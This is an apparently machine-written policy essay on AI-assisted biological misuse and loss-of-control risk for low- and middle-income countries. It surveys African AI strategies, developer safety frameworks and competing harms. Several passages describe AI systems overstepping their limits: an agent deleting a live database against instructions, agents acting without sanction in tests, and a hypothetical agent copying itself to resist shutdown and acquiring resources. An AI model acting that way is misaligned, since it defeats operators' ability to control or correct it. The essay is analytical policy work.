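# Frontier AI misuse and loss-of-control risks in low- and middle-income countries

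## Frontier AI, the countries that build it and what other governments say about its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the agents that run on them, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China train most of these models, but people nearly everywhere use them, and a bad enough attack or accident would also harm people outside the country that trained the model. Most low- and middle-income countries have no such company to regulate, but their governments still have to decide what to do about the risk that someone uses AI to help make or release a disease agent and the risk that AI systems escape the control of the people who run them.

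The threshold for calling a model "frontier" is a convention. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute, sets it at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by people at Chinese institutions, defines the frontier by capability and sets no number. A numerical threshold is easy to write into law but soon goes out of date. Defining the frontier by capability avoids that problem but requires someone to test the models.

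### Misuse, loss of control and the parts of a risk

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of AI to help make, obtain or release a harmful biological agent. For example, a person with some laboratory training but no experience with viruses might ask a chatbot why their attempt to grow one keeps failing. Specialists call the added chance of success "uplift" and measure it against the tools the person would have had anyway, so a chatbot that only repeats a textbook gives none. Policy documents usually group biological misuse with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

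Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's effective direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. An example would be an agent that runs a firm's servers and copies itself to machines elsewhere when the staff try to switch it off. The World Internet Conference report includes a milder case from July 2025, in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform could still step in and add safeguards, so this was only a malfunction. According to Schwab and colleagues, a year later the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

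The usual worry behind loss of control is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that loss of control differs from misuse because the danger comes from the system itself rather than from a person outside it, and that the two call for different safeguards.

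Disaster planners divide a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In an outbreak of an engineered virus, the virus is the hazard. A city with daily flights from the place of the outbreak is exposed, and it is also vulnerable if it has few isolation beds and no laboratory that can identify the virus. The division is useful to a government without a frontier AI company in its country, because it has little control over the hazard but much more over its own hospitals, laboratories and computer systems.

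### Who builds frontier AI and how it reaches other countries

Schwab and colleagues checked which developers had trained a model above California's training-compute threshold by 30 July 2026. Even in France and Canada, where Mistral AI and Cohere release general-purpose models, estimates of training compute put those models below the threshold. Cost explains much of this. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a projection that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027. It also notes that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, while only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access.

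Low access slows the spread of AI but does not prevent it, and the most direct route to it is a phone app. In Ghana, a group that called itself a youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments and articles aimed at influencing the last presidential election, and OpenAI banned its accounts. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) takes the case from OpenAI's own reporting. OpenAI had the usage records and could close the accounts, whereas a Ghanaian regulator would have had to ask the company for the records and for any ban.

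Firms and ministries also rent computing power, and often the models along with it, from foreign cloud companies. Segun and colleagues mention Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres, Alibaba's cloud services in South Africa, and Microsoft's work with G42, an Emirati company. A local data centre gives the host country some leverage over the building and its power supply, but it does not make the country a producer of frontier AI.

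Donor projects are harder to trace. Segun and colleagues give no count of them, though they note in passing that governments and development partners prioritize AI as a way to speed up development in Africa. A donor might, for example, pay for a health advice line that a contractor builds on a commercial model. The health ministry would have no contract for the model, and the model's owner could change or withdraw it.

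Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, adapt the model, build it into other products and pass it on. This spreads responsibility across many parties, as the World Internet Conference report points out. A company can ban an account on its own app, as in the Ghana case, but it cannot ban a copy of its model that runs on somebody else's server, and it will probably never learn what the copy is doing.

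### Three labels for three groups of countries

Writers on this subject often switch between "low- and middle-income countries", "the Global South" and "non-producing countries". The World Bank sets the income groups each year based on national income per head. "Global South" is a political term, with no official list of members, for countries with a shared history of colonial rule or economic marginality. Okolo and Raji use a similar term, the "Global Majority", for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as minorities. A "non-producing" country is any country that does not host a frontier AI developer.

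| Country | Low- or middle-income? | Global South? | Hosts a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, upper-middle | Often counted, usually as an exception | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia | No | No | No |

Like Kenya, Australia has no frontier developer to license, but it has a high-income state's budget and its own AI safety institute. India belongs in both of the poorer groups and had no model above California's threshold in July 2026, but Okolo and Raji describe it as a country with growing AI capabilities, so its entry in the last column may change. China is on the list of low- and middle-income countries but hosts several of the companies that other countries are worried about. It belongs with the United States among the producing states, and "low- and middle-income countries" is best read as excluding it.

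### From Bletchley to the India summit

In November 2023, the UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration covered both deliberate misuse and loss of control, and listed biotechnology among the fields of special concern. The United States, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada then set up AI safety institutes, according to Segun and colleagues. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, frontier developers signed voluntary commitments on safety assessments and on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises to take extra precautions.

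After that, summits and institutes began to drop the word "safety" from their names. France held an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026, and several AI safety institutes renamed themselves security institutes. The agenda also widened. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley meeting, India's technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw pointed to model evaluations and dangerous-capability thresholds as practical tools. He also linked AI safety for India and the Global South to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to computing power and data.

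### What African governments say

Vaishnaw wrote as a summit host, for an international readership. Governments' statements to their own citizens are better evidence of their priorities, and *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines these for Africa. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, issued by ten African states and the African Union, as well as the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union's continental strategy. Iluobe and Selvan read each document in full and coded it by hand because they judged the collection too small and too mixed for automated text analysis.

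Each strategy was rated for tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), emphasis on development, prominence of safety and risk, and depth of institutional detail. Emphasis on development is high in all thirteen countries' strategies and in the African Union's. Seven countries take an instrumental tone, treating AI as a tool that needs management, four are enthusiastic, and only Morocco and South Africa are cautious. The prominence of safety varies widely between strategies, and it differs again in speeches.

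| Safety rating | National strategies (13 countries) | Speeches and statements (10 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Nine countries appear in both columns. Four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) score lower on safety in their leaders' public statements than in their strategies, and only South Africa scores higher. Ethiopia's score drops the most. The essay's epigraph, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI", comes from Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed.

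A government can receive a high rating here without worrying about pandemics or runaway agents. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" safety, which covers present harms such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" safety, which covers concentrated power, weakened human oversight and advanced systems with misaligned goals. Nearly everything they found concerns proximate safety. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risk, and Kenya's deals with data colonialism, lost jobs and the power of platforms. Iluobe and Selvan write in their findings that the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems receive "little attention" and in their conclusion that these risks receive none, but the weaker claim is safer to repeat. Biological misuse does not clearly fit either category, so the study is direct evidence of silence about loss of control and only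 indirect evidence about biology.

Scarce money partly explains this silence about frontier AI risks, since a poor government may see safety as a luxury for later. Iluobe and Selvan add that disinformation and privacy violations, unlike a diffuse future risk, have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, which seems at least as good an explanation.

The study's collection is small, and the essay describes no check on whether a second reader would have given the same ratings. It covers only occasions on which AI was the main topic, and language barriers kept some material out. The introduction mentions strategies from twelve countries, but the method section and the table have thirteen. A more serious inconsistency concerns Ethiopia. The text groups it with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as a country that puts adoption far ahead of safety, but the table gives its strategy a medium-high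 rating. The grouping may be based on the low rating for Ethiopia's speeches, but the essay does not explain the difference.

Iluobe and Selvan also stress that what governments say about AI risks is not the same as what they do, and the two can differ widely, as in South Africa. They rate the country's framework as substantive and its speeches as medium-high on safety. But Schwab and colleagues searched its statutes, guidance and strategies for provisions on general-purpose AI and found none that met their criteria. The only candidate was a draft national policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026.

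Other evidence from Africa supports this. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The African Union's 2024 strategy divides risks into environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values. Okolo and Raji describe the structural risks as those concerning unemployment, intellectual property, gender equality and unequal access to AI. None of the four categories is about weapons or loss of control. These are also the engaged governments, since most African states have no AI strategy to rate.

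### Asia and Latin America

Comparable studies of speeches from Asia and Latin America are hard to find. The closest is the legal mapping by Schwab and colleagues, who collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer. These include India, Brazil, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, as well as Chile, which the World Bank counts as high-income. Their method favours loss of control and CBRN uplift, because any provision on either risk qualified automatically, even in a document about AI in general.

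Among duties to assess large-scale risks, only eleven provisions cover loss of control and eleven cover CBRN uplift, compared with 21 each for fundamental rights and cyber risks. The European Union accounts for five of the eleven in each case, and all five apply before a model's release. Among the poorer countries, India comes closest to imposing such duties. Its non-binding 2025 AI Governance Guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions and include a test of whether people can control a system. The researchers found such a test in only one other jurisdiction, the Australian state of New South Wales.

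Latin America has more binding law, but it covers other subjects. Brazil's duties to assess risk apply to courts that use AI and to those who distribute synthetic campaign material. Peru has prohibitions but no rules on risk assessment, model testing or incident reporting. Chile's bill would bind developers, but it has been before the legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to advance in its present form.

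Poverty cannot be the whole explanation, because rich countries outside the EU do not do much better. South Korea imposes binding duties on AI developers, but its main AI law names no catastrophic risk. Its safety institute does include loss of control in its mandate, whereas the American equivalent concentrates on CBRN and cyber risks, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The African pattern therefore looks typical of governments that regulate AI by how people use it, rather than specific to Africa. Biology also calls for particular caution, because Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national-security instruments, where a state may well keep its policy on biological weapons.

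Income does seem to matter for how prepared countries are, as distinct from what their governments say. The World Internet Conference report uses public information to score 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI risks, from legislation to emergency exercises. High-income countries score much higher than the rest, while the upper-middle-income group and the combined lower-middle- and low-income group score about the same. However, the combined group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, too few to represent other countries at those income levels. The upper-middle-income group includes China, whose frontier AI industry probably raises the average, so Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Viet Nam may be further behind than the group's scores suggest.

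## Why biological misuse and loss of control are put first, and the case for other harms

When governments in low- and middle-income countries write about AI risk, they mostly write about disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs. Frontier developers and many safety researchers begin with biological weapons and loss of control. Neither has caused mass death so far, while disinformation and job losses are already happening. The argument for putting these two risks first therefore rests on the kind of harm they would do rather than on how often they happen.

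Two published lists of criteria cover much of that argument. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for abilities that the company wants to prepare for in advance: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. An ability has to meet all five, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. "Net new" presumably means a danger that AI adds to existing ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises a similar list in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That list favours risks that come specifically from advanced capabilities, have a large and asymmetric impact, move fast, compound or cascade, and are hard or impossible to reverse.

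Both lists include scale, speed and difficulty of reversal in some form. A country that hosts no frontier developer has reason to add two criteria: whether the harm crosses borders, and whether it could keep the harm out on its own.

### Five tests for five harms

Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause several million deaths or severely disrupt the global social and political order. A contagious pathogen could do that, because each infected person can infect others without further effort by the attacker. A toxin has to reach each victim separately, so only part of what policy documents call biological misuse could be catastrophic by this definition. Loss of control covers a wider range of severity than any of the other harms, from an agent that copies itself across one firm's servers to human extinction, which *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*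 (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes as the worst case. Nobody has observed anything like the most severe outcomes, so claims about them rest on argument.

The other three harms have less severe worst cases. A cyberattack on a power grid or a hospital network can kill, but it is hard to see how one would kill millions. Deaths from election disinformation, if any, would be indirect, though Segun and colleagues report that altered audio clips and social media bots worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. Job loss might affect more people than any other harm discussed here, but it would harm each of them less. Segun and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum projection that India and sub-Saharan Africa will supply about two-thirds of new workers in the coming years, and entry-level jobs seem the easiest for AI to take over.

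All five harms can cross borders, but in different ways. Travellers can carry a pathogen abroad, and a hacker or runaway AI agent can reach any machine on a network. Foreigners can produce election disinformation, but they write it for one electorate, and most of the damage stays there. Job loss crosses borders through trade. Abungu and colleagues expect firms in rich countries to automate the telemarketing and IT work they once moved abroad, so a British firm's decision could close a call centre in Manila. Most victims of a contagious pathogen would have had nothing to do with the attacker or the model, so Chin cannot be right to class the risk from such pathogens, along with other CBRN risk, as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on people directly involved in the activity behind it.

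Speed matters because officials need time to notice a problem and respond. Cyberattack is probably the fastest of the five, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* warns of attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". An outbreak takes weeks to grow, but the first of those weeks may pass unnoticed if people carry the virus before they fall ill. Chin splits loss of control into a sudden and a gradual form, and only the sudden form is clearly fast. A fake recording released on the eve of a vote leaves no time for a correction, but most disinformation campaigns build up over months. Job loss usually takes years, and governments that collect labour statistics can track it.

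The harms differ less clearly in how hard they are to reverse. Nobody can recall a virus once it is circulating. Loss of control is hard to reverse almost by definition, so this test adds nothing, and the open question is how likely it is. After a cyberattack, staff can restore systems from backups, but they can't make stolen records private again. Voters can remove a government that won by deceiving them, unless it uses its term to make that impossible. Job loss may be harder to undo than it looks. Abungu and colleagues point out that many poorer countries have relied on cheap labour to sell exports, and if automation removes that advantage, they have no obvious alternative route to growth.

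The last test, whether a country can shield itself, matters most to governments outside the producing states. According to Abungu and colleagues, a government that blocks a foreign AI service cannot stop people from reaching it through virtual private networks, and even China's firewall does not stop everyone. A government could also try to interrupt inference, the computing that produces a model's answers, but it would struggle to identify the right data centres, which might be outside its jurisdiction. These obstacles apply to all five harms whenever the source is a foreign model. A bioterrorist could also use the model in one country to make people ill in another.

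Countries have more power over the consequences, though how much depends on the harm. A health ministry can prepare hospitals for an outbreak, a bank can secure its network and an election commission can rebut a forgery. A government can help people who lose their jobs when a foreign firm closes a call centre, though it cannot make the firm keep the centre open. A small state can do least on its own about loss of control. It can limit what AI agents may do in its own ministries, but those limits do not affect a system that a company trains and runs on another continent.

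Biological misuse involving a contagious agent has the strongest case for coming first. Loss of control could do more harm at worst, but there is less evidence for it. Cyberattack has a weaker case only because its worst outcomes are less severe and defenders can recover from it better. Job loss has a stronger case than its usual absence from lists of frontier risks suggests, because it affects many people, crosses borders and is hard to keep out. It is left off those lists mainly because it is slow.

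### Which risks the developers track

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework built on capability thresholds, and all three include a category for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives biological skills that could help someone make a weapon as its example of an ability that should trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026.

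Loss of control is harder to find because the companies spread it over several categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement partly because it could create new challenges for human control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section on machine-learning research and misalignment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do. These apply at thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, "high-stakes sabotage" and automated research and development. The Anthropic column below covers only these commitments.

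| Risk category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, with radiological and nuclear |
| AI that does AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage or misalignment | Yes | Only through self-improvement | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of beliefs | No | Until 2025 | Yes |
| Job loss | No | No | No |

Such lists usually include cyberattack, partly because it is fast. Cyber ability is also fairly easy to measure, since testers can check whether a model got into the target machine, and the threat is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned training run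 on hold, and that Anthropic, too, found that its models had breached real systems during tests. Cyber skill also adds to the risk of loss of control, because an agent that can break into other systems has a better chance of breaking out of its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has reached consensus on much the same threats, which Chin lists as CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

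The companies disagree about manipulation, the category closest to what African governments worry about. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyber, CBRN and model autonomy. In April 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. Its definition covers models with powerful manipulative capabilities that someone could use to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The ChatGPT comments in Ghana's election would probably not come close to meeting that definition.

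OpenAI still addresses the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. The framework covers cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU code of practice names. OpenAI's list for regulators is therefore longer than the one it uses for its own decisions, which suggests that a regulator with a large enough market can add to what a company tracks. The shorter list may also change, since The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that a new version of the Preparedness Framework is coming.

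### Six reasons for concern in the Global South

In December 2024, Abungu and colleagues gave six reasons why the Global South should care about "highly capable AI", most of which have little to do with weapons or loss of control. They use the term for the leading systems of the next five to ten years, which they expect to match or outdo people at many economically valuable tasks. They exclude China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore from the Global South.

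The case for other harms starts with the economy. AI would replace online work first, then manual work once robots improve. Most of the profits would go to the countries that build the models, so the gap between rich and poor countries would widen even if total output grew.

Their second reason is armed conflict. Autonomous weapons let a side put fewer of its soldiers at risk, which makes it politically easier to start a war. Some scholars have replied that rebels and poor armies lack the expertise and computing power for such weapons. Abungu and colleagues answer that foreign patrons can supply them, and mention accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have sent drones and weapons to the warring parties in Sudan. They discuss biological weapons in a single paragraph of this argument, saying that a future model might give untrained people step-by-step directions for designing,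 building and testing a pathogen, and that states or armed groups might then use it in war. A government that relied on this paper for its view of biological risk would look mainly at its own conflicts and could overlook a lone attacker in a peaceful country far away.

The next harms are authoritarian rule and manipulation. An autocrat could use AI agents to watch dissidents and delete their posts around the clock, and armed machines would be less likely than soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Abungu and colleagues argue that countries with a recent history of dictatorship and weak courts are especially vulnerable. They note that by 1977 only four Latin American nations were free of dictatorship. For manipulation, they cite a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in the Global North did. In Brazil, trust in AI was also much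 higher than understanding of it. Their evidence that people who trust AI are more easily manipulated by it is weaker. It rests partly on a correlation between education and belief in scientific misinformation, and they suggest that manipulation may work the same way.

The fifth reason is cultural. Models learn from internet text that over-represents some societies, and developers then adjust them with human ratings or written principles, which bring in the values of the raters or writers. Abungu and colleagues doubt that further training on local data would change much, but they offer little evidence for this claim, which could be tested.

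The last harm is mass death caused by misalignment. Developers find it hard to specify what they want, and human raters sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. A capable system might then pursue a goal that nobody intended. It might also avoid shutdown and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. The examples of misbehaviour available in 2024 were small, such as a program that won a game by exploiting glitches. Agents have since acted without permission in real computer systems, so there is better evidence for the early steps of the argument, but the step from there to mass death is still an inference.

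Abungu and colleagues do not present the order as a ranking, but their introduction names only the first five reasons and leaves out mass death, and biological misuse has no heading of its own. They make a good case for paying attention to frontier AI, but the claim that biological misuse and loss of control should come before unemployment or repression needs a separate argument.

### Harms that model tests do not detect

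Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, disputes how the global safety agenda sets its priorities. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026), she separates model risks, which arise from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise from how institutions use it and on whom. Help with a biological weapon is a model risk. Her examples of deployment risks include a credit score that shuts informal workers out of loans, a digital identity scheme that people cannot refuse, and an automated welfare system with no way to appeal.

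Orembo calls the frontier risks "legitimate concerns" that deserve serious attention. She objects that safety institutes test for little else, so a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still do harm in a place its testers never considered. She cites a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that machine translation had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Developers seldom run safety tests in the languages where this happens.

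She also argues that the usual safety instruments depend on a country's institutions. A transparency report, for example, is useful only where journalists read it, a data protection authority can demand answers, and a court can order a remedy.

A defender of the current priorities could reply that a test for biological weapons skills was never meant to catch a bad translation. That is true, but Orembo's objection is about where the testers and the money go. Reversibility gives a better reply, because a ministry can switch off a faulty welfare system but not an epidemic. Her argument about institutions weakens even this reply, because a wrongly refused benefit is reversible only if somebody hears the appeal. A patient who has swallowed insecticide may also be beyond help anywhere. How reversible a harm is depends partly on the country, which developers' criteria do not take into account.

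The same argument also supports prioritising frontier risks, because weak institutions make both kinds of harm worse. A country with unreliable electricity and an underfunded health service will handle an engineered outbreak badly too. Orembo calls deployment risks "existential" because of their slow violence, but she does not estimate how many people they injure or impoverish. Her case supports testing imported systems in local languages and institutions, but it is not a reason to stop testing for biological misuse, and she does not ask for that.

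### Africa's wider risk profile

Segun and colleagues sort Africa's AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, following the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Malicious use includes surveillance, disinformation, foreign influence, military AI, cybercrime and abuse of women and girls. Malfunction covers unreliable and biased systems, and the systemic risks are to jobs and the environment. Biological misuse is not among their headings. "Loss of control" appears in one, but the text beneath it is about armed drones, militants who might capture AI-enabled weapons, and private military contractors such as the Wagner Group. In these cases, people would lose control of weapons to other people, without any AI system needing to escape human control.

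Many of their examples come from daily life. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and steal mobile money. The telecoms company MTN uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions, which affects its call-centre staff. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to its outsourcing association, and many do work that AI could take over. Discarded hardware adds to the electronic waste at Agbogbloshie, a dump in Accra, and data centres compete for water in countries where it is already scarce.

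These harms already have victims, whereas an AI-assisted pandemic remains hypothetical. It is less clear how much AI contributes to them. Segun and colleagues cite 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in the last quarter of 2024, but this figure covers all threats, not just those involving AI. Most false claims about COVID-19 spread before ChatGPT existed. Much of the fraud, rumour and waste would remain without AI, so a government may do more about them through police, schools and waste laws than through AI policy. The same question applies to biological misuse, where researchers dispute the evidence on how much AI would help an attacker.

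The two agendas overlap in one of their cases, the Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where false stories led people to refuse treatment and even to attack health workers. If AI makes such stories easier to produce, it also makes any epidemic harder to contain, including an engineered one. A health ministry's spending on answering rumours is therefore partly spending on biosecurity.

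### Electricity first, and safety as a luxury good

The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa should not be talking about AI while it lacks widespread access to electricity. Iluobe and Selvan quote him as a sceptic about leapfrogging, the hope that AI will let poor countries skip stages of development as mobile phones did. His point applies equally to AI safety. People make the same argument about health, saying that patients are dying now because clinics lack power or medicines, while a rogue AI system may never kill anyone.

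In this argument, safety is what economists call a luxury good, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. On this view, a poor government that ignores AI safety is acting sensibly, because it is addressing shortages in health, education and infrastructure first.

Iluobe and Selvan accept that this has some merit and make two replies. The first is that the most important AI risks for Africa are not distant, because disinformation, surveillance misuse and job displacement have already arrived and dependence on foreign technology is growing. This answers anyone who thinks all AI safety can wait, but if anything it strengthens the case for dealing with other harms before biological misuse and loss of control.

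Their other reply is that the trade-off between safety and opportunity is not inevitable, because it is shaped by politics and by large technology firms, which influence governments' priorities. This may well explain how governments came to neglect safety. But even without lobbying from technology firms, a finance minister would still have to choose between funding a testing laboratory and funding a power line.

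Two other arguments for addressing the frontier risks seem stronger. People without electricity may have little contact with chatbots, but they can catch a virus like anyone else, so countries are exposed to biological misuse whatever their level of development. Some preparations also cost little or have everyday uses. Employing two officials to follow frontier AI costs almost nothing compared with a national grid, and a laboratory that could identify an engineered pathogen would spend most of its time on cholera or measles. The luxury-good argument is stronger against expensive projects, such as a national institute that tests frontier models by itself, and against any plan that takes scarce specialists away from ministries that already have too few.

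### Did the producers choose the list?

At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, a delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Orembo reports both this remark and a South African demand for frameworks that reflect developing-country realities. Costa Rica's science minister added that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure. Such remarks reflect a suspicion that companies prefer to discuss dangers only they can test for, rather than jobs or their own market power.

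Some evidence suggests that these risks are put first partly because companies can test for them. OpenAI's criteria require a risk to be measurable, and a company can measure mainly what a model does in a laboratory, so harms that depend on what a Kenyan lender or a Peruvian court does are excluded from the start. Researchers can then repeat this selection. Chin analyses six catastrophic risks and explains that he chose three of them, CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control, because frontier companies typically test for them. A minister who consulted both the companies and the academic literature might mistake them for two independent sources that agree.

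GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece first published in Forbes, offers a reply, arguing that governments with very different political systems have converged on four dangers: cyber escalation, biological and chemical uplift, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems their operators cannot reliably control. Its evidence includes risk frameworks from China and the United Arab Emirates, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and guidance from the EU and India. According to the piece, almost no government disputes the danger of biological and chemical uplift, and autonomy is the most debated of the four.

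Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Schwab and colleagues found that South Korea's main AI law names no catastrophic risk and that Brazil's rules cover other subjects. Neither is strong evidence of agreement about pathogens. Governments that have said nothing about biological uplift have not endorsed the list, and GCSP's piece itself notes that India and many countries in the Global South approach AI governance differently, with more interest in who gets access to frontier models.

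The EU is a better example because its code lists the same four risks. ASIS International quotes the European Commission on two of them: lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. An authority can evidently arrive at this list without having a frontier company, although the EU is rich and has far more experts than most governments.

Even if the companies did choose which risks to put first, a pandemic would be just as dangerous. Their involvement is a reason to check whether the list leaves out other harms, such as job loss, but a poor reason to remove the risks already on it. The critics in Geneva mostly asked for a share in the decisions, and a government can want that and still worry about pandemics.

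### Likeliest, worst and most worth an official's time

Part of this dispute comes from treating three questions as one: which AI harm is most likely, which would be worst, and where a government's next official would do the most good. Orembo and Segun and colleagues are right about the first, because fraud, biased decisions and disinformation are happening now. The worst harm would be a contagious engineered pathogen or a severe loss of control. Answering these two questions does not settle the third.

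The expected value of extra work on a harm is the product of three quantities: the probability of the harm, the loss if it happens, and the share of that loss the work would prevent. Suppose that voice-cloning fraud is certain to cost a country $20 million a year and that a small team could prevent a tenth of it, saving $2 million a year. Suppose also that an engineered epidemic has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost $10 billion, and that a similar team could reduce the damage by 5%. That team's expected saving is $500,000 a year, so the fraud team is the better investment. If the chance of an epidemic is instead one in 200, the expected saving rises to $2.5 million and the epidemic team is the better investment. These numbers are invented, but the real ranking can also depend on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of five.

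People often take neglect of a problem as a sign that extra work on it will achieve a lot, since the first people to look at a problem tend to find the easy improvements. African governments give frontier risks little attention, so by that reasoning the first few officials to work on them could achieve a good deal. But a government may also neglect a problem because it can do little about it, and how much a national government can do differs between harms. Nobody abroad will repair Kenya's welfare software or check a translation into Quechua, so national officials have a strong reason to work on deployment harms, whatever their size. They also have a strong reason to prepare for biological attack, because natural outbreaks will require the same staff and laboratories even if chatbots turn out to give attackers no help.

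Loss of control is harder to justify as a priority for a small country. One more official working on it in Lusaka or La Paz will hardly change how a company in California trains its models, and if the work did succeed, nearly all of the benefit would go to people in other countries. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the problem to others. Abungu and colleagues recommend that like-minded countries form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments, and that they set up expert study groups at home focused on highly capable AI. The case for a small country giving loss of control extra attention depends largely on whether such coalitions can win concessions from those companies and governments.

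## How AI-assisted biological misuse could harm a country that builds no frontier AI

Someone trying to cause an outbreak would need the knowledge to plan it, the materials, the laboratory skill to make the agent and a way to release it. A contagious agent would then have to spread beyond its first victims. AI helps with some of these far more than with others, so a model can answer virology questions very well without making an attack much more likely.

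An AI-assisted biological attack could harm a country without a frontier AI company in two ways. Travellers could bring in a pathogen that someone made abroad, or a person inside the country could try to make one with the help of a foreign model.

### From intent to outbreak

Researchers know least about how AI affects intent. A chatbot might make a project look feasible to someone who would otherwise have given up, but nobody seems to have measured this.

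General chatbots help most with knowledge. They can explain a scientific paper in plain words, answer follow-up questions and combine information from many sources. Much of that information is already in textbooks or online, which limits how much chatbots add. An AI agent can do the paperwork for ordering materials, but a person still has to pay, take delivery and pass any checks the seller makes.

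Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognizing unhealthy cells at a glance. Releasing an agent is also physical work. After a release, the course of an outbreak depends mainly on the pathogen and on how well the health system copes.

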